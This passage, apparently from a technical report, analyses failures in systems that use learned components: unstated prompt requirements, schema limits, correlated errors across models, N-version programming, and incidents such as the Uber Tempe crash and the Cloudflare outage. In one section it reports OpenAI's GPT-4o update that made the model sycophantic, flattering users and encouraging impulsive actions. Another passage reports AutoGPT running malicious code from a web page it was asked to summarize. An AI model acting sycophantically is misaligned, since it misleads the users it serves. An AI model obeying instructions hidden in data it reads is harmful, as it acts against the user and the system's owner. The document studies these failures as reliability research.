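Yang and colleagues count an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98 percent of the outputs meet it. This happened in 41.1 percent of cases, where a case is one requirement with one prompt and one model. The share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format and 22.9 percent for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about bad weather. The insurer's rule about slow leaks is also conditional, since it matters only for the few claims where the damage began before anyone noticed it.

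A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after an update. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was on average 48 percent less likely than the May 2024 version to write text that readers could skim. These models are old now, and most requirements, stated or not, held up much better than that. But a developer who never wrote a requirement down probably has no test for it, so she may learn of the loss from her users. Yang and colleagues (2026) repeat the main figures in their conference paper. Their experiments covered only prompts, so they don't show how often updates to conventional software break requirements that nobody wrote down.

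Stating everything in the prompt also caused a problem, because models met individual requirements less often when the prompt contained many of them. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, average accuracy fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. If misses were independent, a model with 85 percent accuracy on each of 19 requirements would meet all of them in less than 5 percent of its outputs. Some requirements conflicted, such as a demand for skimmable text and other demands about format. Accuracy on others fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" dropped by 81.3 percentage points.

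This is feature interaction inside a single prompt. A programmer who adds a nineteenth check to a conventional program doesn't normally make the other eighteen less reliable. The result therefore supports the claim that learned components create more unplanned interactions, at least for tasks where the alternative is a set of separate rules. *You can't be model agnostic if you're hand-tuning prompts*, an essay for developers, describes the same problem in practice, where quick fixes to a prompt undo earlier instructions and the accumulated fixes suit only one model.

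Yang and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the best subset of requirements to state. It raised accuracy by 3.8 percent on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent, mainly by leaving out what the model does anyway. But the model is more likely to stop meeting unstated requirements after an update, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing all known requirements after every change of prompt or model, including those the prompt omits.

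### How many outputs a developer must inspect

A developer can test only the requirements she knows about, and she often discovers a missing one by reading outputs until something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how many she needs to read. Let p_relevant be the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, p_violated the share of those where the output breaks it, and p_noticed the probability that she spots the violation. Any one output then reveals the problem with a probability equal to the product of the three. To discover it with probability p_s, she must inspect

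N = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − p_relevant · p_violated · p_noticed)

In the example, the requirement applies to 20 percent of inputs, the model violates it in half of those cases, and the developer notices every violation. She therefore has a 0.1 chance of discovering the requirement from any one output. For a 95 percent chance of discovery, N is log 0.05 / log 0.9, or about 28.4, so she has to read 29 outputs.

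That number is manageable, but it grows quickly for rarer problems. Suppose slow leaks make up 1 percent of the insurer's claims, the model picks the wrong date for half of them, and a reader who compares the record with the letter overlooks half the wrong dates. The product is 0.0025 and N is 1,197. The reader would have to start again after each update, and the calculation covers only one missing requirement.

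A typed interface makes errors of form much easier to find, because a program can check every output and catch every impossible date. The interface doesn't help with the record in the table, where p_noticed depends on how carefully a person reads the letter.

### Consistent misreading

A developer could check whether a request is ambiguous by asking the model the same question several times and looking for disagreement. Several methods for detecting ambiguous programming tasks rely on the model interpreting an ambiguous request differently on different occasions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that these methods often fail to warn of ambiguity.

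In one study, three models each wrote ten small programs for every task, and the ten programs were run on the same inputs to see whether they behaved identically. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests required the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "cat", the programs would return 7.5 instead of 3. Because the programs agree, repeated sampling doesn't reveal that the request could be read another way.

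In MBPP, a set of beginner-level programming tasks, the ten programs generated for a task behaved identically and were all wrong for 10 to 16 percent of the original tasks, depending on the model. The share was 23 to 55 percent when the task descriptions were deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

Repeated sampling still has some use, since inconsistency between programs rose by a factor of 2.79 on average when the descriptions were worse. Consistent errors also have causes other than ambiguity. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, 18 to 32 percent of the original tasks produced them, and vaguer descriptions did not raise that share. Difficulty probably explains most of those cases. A program also counts as wrong if it differs from what the original task's author intended. If a description contradicts itself, nobody could reliably recover that intention, and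 human programmers would presumably fail many of the same tests.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever its programs disagree. With ambiguous descriptions, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still well below its 75.8 percent on the original tasks. The system returned a wrong program without asking anything for between 11 and 49.7 percent of the altered tasks, depending on the set.

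More samples help somewhat. If 300 programs all agree, one can be 95 percent confident that the model would choose another reading less than 1 percent of the time. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this many samples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391 for 378 small tasks. Agreement among the programs is also no evidence that the model's usual reading is right.

Hand-written rules also repeat their mistakes, as the touchdown code on Mars Polar Lander would have done. But a rule shows how the programmer interpreted the requirement, so a reviewer might catch a mistake. A person can also read the programs in this experiment before using them. The insurer's model returns only a date, and if it wrongly returned May 12 ten times in a row, the repetition would make that date look more trustworthy.

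### Defects in working applications

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, looked for problems of this kind in 100 open-source applications that search a store of documents and add relevant passages to a language model's prompt. They examined the code and more than 3,000 issue reports, and found 546 defects of 18 types. 77 of the applications had more than three types.

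They define an integration failure as one in which each part meets its own specification but the parts fail together, much as Leveson describes accidents in which no component failed. In practice, they counted a failure only if developers could reduce it by changing how the parts interact, without retraining the model or altering other people's code.

Twenty-six applications had trouble with the format of the model's output. A finance module in h2oGPT, a program for working with documents, needed output in a data format called JSON, but the model sometimes returned something else and decoding failed. At other times the output decoded correctly but lacked a dollar sign or had a timestamp in the wrong format. More applications, 83, didn't check whether the model could handle the format of its input, so a scanned PDF might reach it as an empty file. In 77, the prompt gave the model too little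 context or guidance.

One of the security defects shows what can happen without a boundary between data and instructions. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer, could run malicious code after a user asked it to summarize a web page, which it should have treated as data.

Another example shows how a strict interface helps. DB-GPT translates users' questions into commands in the database language SQL. In a test with 1,534 questions, 24 percent of its commands contained syntax errors, and the database rejected them. That rate is high, but the errors are visible. Shao and colleagues found that rules, or a second attempt with the error message in the prompt, could repair 26.9 percent of them. But a command with valid syntax that looks up the wrong column would run without an error message.

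The survey shows that integration defects were widespread in these applications, but it did not compare them with conventional programs. Around 40 percent of the applications were less than a year old, and young projects tend to have many defects of any kind. Several of the 18 types of defect, such as dropped connections and unreleased memory, also occur in ordinary software. The most common defect, which affected 85 applications, was sending the model more text than it could process, and newer models accept far more. Shao and colleagues also count some invented answers as integration defects because a better prompt would have made them less likely, but one could equally call them failures of the model.

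More recent work suggests that many developers still leave out available precautions. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) searched 692 open-source projects for nine questionable practices, including requesting output without a fixed structure and not specifying the model version. At least one appeared in 73.5 percent of the projects. These practices don't necessarily cause failures, and some have little to do with interactions. But a project that doesn't fix the model version can receive an update that no one on the project chose to install.

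### How far schemas reach

Developers can put a typed interface around a language model. They write a schema listing each field with its type and allowed values, and have a program reject any output that doesn't conform. They can also enforce the schema during generation, which is called constrained decoding. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program removes the tokens that would break the schema before selecting one.

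Restricting the model's output to a schema can make a malformed date impossible, but it may also hide the model's uncertainty. In a simplified example, the model gives "unclear" a probability of 60 percent, May 12 25 percent, and March 1 15 percent. If the schema allows only dates, the program removes "unclear", and the probability of May 12 rises to 25/40, or 62.5 percent. The payment rule then receives an ordinary date for a claim that the unconstrained model would probably have marked "unclear". The insurer can avoid this by adding "unclear" to the allowed values.

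In tests, models follow schemas far more reliably than they fill in the right values. For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the output with the correct one. On 5,000 items from encyclopedia articles, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97 percent of the time, but only 82.5 percent of its values were exactly right. The best model got 83.0 percent right. On meeting transcripts, the best result was 23.7 percent. In one transcript, participants said a product was for people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35".

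Exact matching understates the models' accuracy because it marks "United States" wrong when the expected answer is "American", and marks a correct list wrong if the order differs. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and they appear to have a commercial link to one of the models. But they directly tested whether enforcing the schema makes more of the values correct. For three models on the meeting transcripts, enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, even compliance with the schema fell, from 86.9 to 80.8 percent.

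A manual check gave similar results. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) took 100 outputs from GPT-5-nano, a small model, all of which conformed to their schemas. Three of the researchers compared every value with its source web page and changed 272 of 858, or 31.7 percent. They started from the model's answers and may have missed some errors, so the true share could be higher. The company behind the web-extraction software that supplied the data paid for the study. In one subject area of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from PDFs, 90 percent of outputs were valid but only 12.5 percent passed.

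Brach and colleagues also replaced existing answers in part of their collection with new ones from GPT-5-nano. The two sets of answers had largely the same fields, but 74.4 percent of the values in shared fields differed. Some of these differences may be harmless changes of wording, but a developer who switched models and checked only the structure of the output would have missed nearly all of them.

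A better schema can catch some errors of meaning. The insurer could replace "date of loss" with three fields, for the day the damage began, the day someone noticed it and the day of the repair, and require a quotation from the letter for each. The model would then probably put May 12 in the repair field. The insurer could also block automatic payment when the day the damage began is unclear. But someone has to anticipate slow leaks to know that these fields are needed.

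### How far tolerance reaches

Shao and colleagues point out that conventional components usually require a strict format, whereas language models accept many. This flexibility can prevent failures. Suppose the insurer's claim form changes "Date of loss" to "Date of damage". A rule that looks for the old label finds nothing, and every claim goes to a clerk until a programmer updates the rule. A language model will probably still find the date. It may also convert "the Tuesday after Easter" to April 7, 2026, where a strict date parser would fail. Small mismatches like these are a common source of unplanned interactions in conventional software, so a component that tolerates them removes some of the ways a change in one program can disrupt another.

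Now suppose the new label is "Date reported". The strict rule stops again, this time correctly, because the form no longer collects the date that the payment rule needs. The language model may distinguish the two dates, or it may treat the date of the report as the date of loss. In the second case, the record passes every check and the payment rule uses the wrong date for every claim on the new form.

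Suppose the insurer's forms change 100 times, and 95 of the changes affect only the wording while 5 affect the meaning. The strict rule stops all 100 times. If the model handles the 95 wording changes correctly and misreads 2 of the other 5, the insurer has exchanged 100 interruptions for 2 silent errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many claims are processed before someone notices the errors. A clerk can work through a day's backlog after an interruption, but a silent error might affect payments for months.

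The insurer can keep much of the benefit of both by letting the model read the new form while a simple program compares the form's labels with last month's and alerts a person to any change. The person would then decide whether "Date reported" still means what the payment rule assumes.

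## Measurements of errors that models share

An insurer that doesn't trust one language model to find the date of loss can ask five models and use the answer that most of them give. This is meant to cancel out individual errors and make the group predictable even if each model's mistakes are not, but it works only if the models make different mistakes.

### When errors average out

Suppose n models estimate a repair cost. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes equally correlated errors as the sum of a shared part and a private part:

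error of model j = σ · (√ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j)

U is the same random number for every model, while ξ_j varies independently from one model to the next. Averaging the estimates leaves U as it is, but the private parts increasingly cancel out:

variance of the mean = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each estimate has a standard deviation of €100 and the errors are independent, the average of five estimates has a standard deviation of €45, and the average of a hundred has one of €10. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.4, these figures rise to €72 and €64, and the standard deviation stays above €63 however many models are averaged. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the same loss as an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Five models with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. The formula covers only random scatter,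 and averaging does not reduce an overestimate of €50 that every model makes.

Votes work in a similar way. Suppose the insurer asks five models whether the damage began before the policy did, and each model is wrong 10 percent of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three models are. With independent errors, the probability of this is

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. If all five models make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and the insurer has paid for four extra models for nothing. In between, suppose a certain 5 percent of questions defeat all five models, which make their other errors independently. The majority is then wrong in 5.1 percent of cases, and adding more models can't reduce this below 5 percent.

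Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. If two models give the right date and the other three each give a different wrong one, the right date still wins. But it is outvoted if all three choose the plumber's invoice date because it is the most obvious date in the letter.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on 12,032 harder ones. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60 percent on the first set, compared with 33 percent by chance, and 42 percent on the second, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim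 and colleagues accounted for these similarities.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three quarters of the people who miss a question pick one tempting option, and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options, two of them chosen at random will agree 59 percent of the time. The 60 percent figure therefore doesn't prove that the models have a common defect, and it doesn't measure how often two models miss the same question.

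In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a version of kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance from the random-seed experiments. It starts from the probability that two models choose the same option if each chooses at random according to its own probabilities. To adjust for accuracy, it corrects for the agreement expected from two independent models that give the right options the same average probabilities as the pair being compared. Using probabilities instead of top answers avoids exaggerating small differences between models. If one model gives two options 49 and 51 percent and another gives them 51 and 49 percent, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical.

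Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

Later evidence on this trend is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and one that anyone can download was only 0.07. But Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the opposite when twelve models wrote programs for 224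 problems. The stronger models' programs overlapped less in which tests they failed than the weaker models' programs did. The effect of capability may depend on the task.

### Shared defects or hard questions?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the data that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used. It accounted for differences in question difficulty, which make even unrelated models tend to fail on the same questions. Most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

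However, the analysis can only estimate a question's difficulty from how many models miss it. If all the models share a defect, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, but adding models from other companies revealed their similarity. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, and conclude that these data can't show which explanation is right.

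For an insurer that relies on a vote among models, how often the models fail together matters more than why. Suppose a fifth of all claims are hard, and each model guesses on those, getting half of them wrong, but is always right about the rest. Each model is then wrong on 10 percent of all claims. The models' errors on the hard claims are independent, so an analysis that accounts for difficulty finds no excess correlation. Yet a majority vote of five models is still wrong on half the hard claims, or 10 percent of all claims, which is no better than one model.

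### What a panel of models is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the models' nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Comparing models in pairs can hide how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models have four equally likely outcomes: all three are wrong, only the first is wrong, only the second is wrong, or only the third is wrong. Each model is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

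Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers, including several leading models of 2026, all failed on the same problem more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), while a standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also look like a unanimous failure. If the key is right, no vote among the models could have solved those problems, because none of the 67 answers was correct.

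A majority vote may miss the right answer even when one model gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But models' errors can also correlate without the models sharing a flaw, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison may partly reflect different questions.

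A group's average performance can be predicted even when its members share errors, as long as someone has measured those errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analyzed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. They estimated the correlations between the models' errors on half the questions and used them to predict how well committees would do on the other half. The predictions had an R² of 0.967, compared with 0.840 when they assumed the errors were independent. An insurer whose models vote on claims could make a similar forecast for claims like those it had tested, but it still wouldn't know which claims the vote would get wrong.

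### Programs written separately

Different programmers also make the same mistakes when they write conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

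Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Only 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points must be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which engineers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They also warned that their result came from a single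 problem and fairly short programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points, but the specification asked about the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller.

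Joint failures were 3.7 times as common as expected among the agents' programs and ten times as common among the students'. This difference doesn't show that the agents' errors were more independent, because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for most of the agents' 115 expected joint failures. Among programs in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as expected.

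Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the drop came from outvoting the one poor program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. Voting did not correct the circle mistake when two or more programs in a group shared it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues found a similar partial benefit. A vote among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but 24 percent when the same model had written all five. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

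These experiments undermine the assumption that separate development is enough to make errors independent, whether people or machines do the developing, although they don't show that models share more errors than people do. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify that assumption at the reliability levels required for the most critical systems.

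### One model behind several boxes

The insurer might unknowingly create one of Perrow's common-mode connections, like the software that Ariane 5's two measuring units shared. Suppose it buys a claim reader, a program that checks the claim reader's answers, and a fraud detector, each from a different company. The three would appear as separate boxes on its system diagram. If all three companies use the same language model, a letter that misleads the claim reader may also mislead the other two programs.

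Kim and colleagues found two models that show how hard this can be to detect. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions in the first set (some 3,100), and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. We can't tell from these figures why the models' answers match, but a customer who used one model to check the other would have had almost no protection.

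Less extreme similarities also weaken a check. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, this overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the marking model, because wrong answers that matched its own were marked correct. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after accuracy was controlled for.

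A company can disclose which language model its product runs on, just as it can list its code libraries. Shared training data is harder to trace, and so is a misconception that two programmers picked up from the same textbook. The insurer can reduce its dependence on any of these by using a check that doesn't share them, such as asking the customer to confirm the date.

### Shared errors and random seeds

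Two models can share most of their errors and still differ on many inputs, so these results are compatible with the random-seed experiments, which showed that even two versions of one model can behave differently. In the yes-or-no test by Zhou and colleagues, about one in six of each retrained model's errors was its own, yet the errors of two models had a correlation of about 0.8.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the shared and private parts of the error more directly. In its experiment, 15 models made rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied almost independently around its average. But the models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.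 Thirty answers from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

Unusual inputs can reveal the differences, as the distorted pictures did for image classifiers, but they don't always. Nogueira and colleagues report that their programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests, with average scores of 3.39 and 2.04. Most of that increase comes from how they calculated the score, which grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. There were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which alone would have raised the score to roughly 3.0.

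If the insurer replaces one of its five models, the vote may still get a letter about a slow leak wrong, because the new model makes the same mistake as the others. The replacement may also break a rule that a programmer wrote to handle errors that only the old model made.

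## Accident and incident reports involving learned components

Experiments mostly test models outside working systems, while incident reports describe systems in real use. Five of these reports give enough detail to work out which parts behaved as designed and which combination went wrong. In all five, the model only processed its inputs. AI agents can also pursue goals in unexpected ways. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* discusses security incidents of this kind at OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Those incidents are more relevant to what agents try to do than to how well a network fits into a larger program.

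### A changing label in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo with an experimental self-driving system from Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labeled her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels it gave her and the paths it predicted:

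| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
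| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Explicit rules helped the system predict each object's path from its label. The system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it treated that object as stationary. It could also use an object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the label changed.

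Calculating a speed takes at least two positions. Suppose a pedestrian is 6 metres to the left of a car's path and, one second later, 4.6 metres. She is walking at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. If the software discards the first position because its label for her has changed from "vehicle" to "other", she appears to be standing still. In Tempe, the software repeatedly discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions in this way. When a label did last long enough for the system to use them, it still predicted the wrong path because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

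The delay then triggered a separate rule for emergencies. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. If avoiding a collision required more than that, it waited one second, in case the alarm was false or the human driver took over. After the wait, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. To stop from a speed v within a distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of

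a = v² / (2d)

The recorded speeds suggest that 2.5 seconds before impact the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact and needed to decelerate at about 4.2 m/s² to stop in time. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and needed about 8.3 m/s². These estimates ignore the time that brakes take to build up force. In those 1.3 seconds, the label changed twice more, and the braking required went from within the system's limit to above it, which the system treated as an emergency in which it was designed to wait. The human driver heard no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact.

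Volvo's own emergency brake might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no rule for which system's braking command took priority. This conflict is the same kind of feature interaction as the one between call waiting and call forwarding, and Uber avoided it by disabling one of the features. On a test track, a standard Volvo of this model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

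The part that labeled objects was almost certainly a trained model. The technical report explains what the rules did with each label, but not why the labels kept changing. Hand-written rules for recognizing a woman with a bicycle at night would probably have done no better. Discarding her earlier positions, however, was an ordinary design choice, and Uber reversed it. When its engineers ran the sensor data through software from September 2018, the software recognized a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version included other changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tracking rule.

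The accident was also probably foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. The drivers' training covered this, but the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a reason for several contributing factors. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analyzed 48 reports and other documents on the crash and also found many organizational weaknesses. For example, Uber had reduced the number of test drivers per car from two to one five months before the crash. This fits the view of Kroll and colleagues that disasters usually come from known hazards.

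The crash is good evidence that a learned component's unstable output can combine dangerously with strict rules, but it is ambiguous evidence on whether a rule-based component would have been safer.

### Changes that looked good separately

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

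The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each had looked beneficial individually. To see how they could still combine badly, consider how this stage of training works. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In simplified form, the total reward is a weighted sum:

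R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + w₃·r₃ + …

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one. A new signal based on users' ratings scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher, and a second change has the same effect. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.1, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training pushes the model towards it. OpenAI believes that its changes weakened the main signal's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how it weighted the signals.

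Testing changes one at a time was one weakness. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had used the same kind of rating as a training signal for the update. Because of this common-mode connection between training and testing, a model trained to earn approval was likely to pass a test that measured approval.

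Conventional software can fail in a similar way. In July 2026, a region of Microsoft's cloud service Azure lost its outside connections when repair software took too many network devices out of service at once. A safety check had approved the removals because it examined each device separately and not their combined effect, as Surfing Complexity recounts.

The Azure engineers could identify the missing check, but OpenAI had no rule about flattery to delete. It first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then replaced the whole model with the previous version. If OpenAI's explanation is right, this incident supports the claim that training adds unplanned connections, because a signal meant to reward helpful answers also changed how the model responded to people's anger and doubts. There is no rule-based version to compare the model with,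 because nobody knows how to write one that can discuss any personal problem.

### Faults in the code around a model

Some incidents involve a learned component without depending on anything it learned. Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects traffic for many websites, uses a trained model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing about 60 features, which are the traits it considers, and Cloudflare's computers receive a new version every few minutes. On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that produced the list had never specified which database to search, and with the new permissions it began to return duplicates. The file grew beyond 200 features, the most that the software had reserved memory for, and the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed. The result, according to Cloudflare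 (2025), was its worst outage since 2019. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.)

Customers on the older version saw no error messages, but every request got a score of zero, so those who blocked bots also turned away large numbers of real visitors. As on Qantas flight 72, the value was false but had a valid form.

The outage counts against the claim that the learned component itself is to blame, because the model's opacity played no part in it. The same query and limit would have caused the same crash if the file had contained hand-written rules. A programmer who writes rules does normally name each field she uses, whereas this feature list came automatically from the columns of a table. But rule-based filters also download long lists that change often, and any program can reject a bad file and keep the previous one.

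Ordinary code also caused the problems with Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and an attempted repair exposed it.

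Ordinary code picks each token of a language model's output from those the model rates as likely. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped before this step, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch between calculations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking an error in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. With the workaround gone, the routine sometimes returned completely wrong results.

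Suppose the insurer's model gives the correct date, March 12, a probability of 90 percent, May 12 a probability of 8 percent, and all other dates combined 2 percent. If the routine, which is ordinary code, drops March 12, the probability of May 12 rises to 8/10, or 80 percent.

This error was itself hard to understand because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. So an interaction can be baffling even when a network doesn't cause it. But replacing a simple rule, such as one that copies a date from a form, with a network adds a good deal of conventional code, including code to choose among likely tokens and to run the model across dozens of chips. That code can also interact in unplanned ways. The compiler error therefore supports the claim only if "learned component" includes everything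 needed to run the model.

### Many cars asking for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

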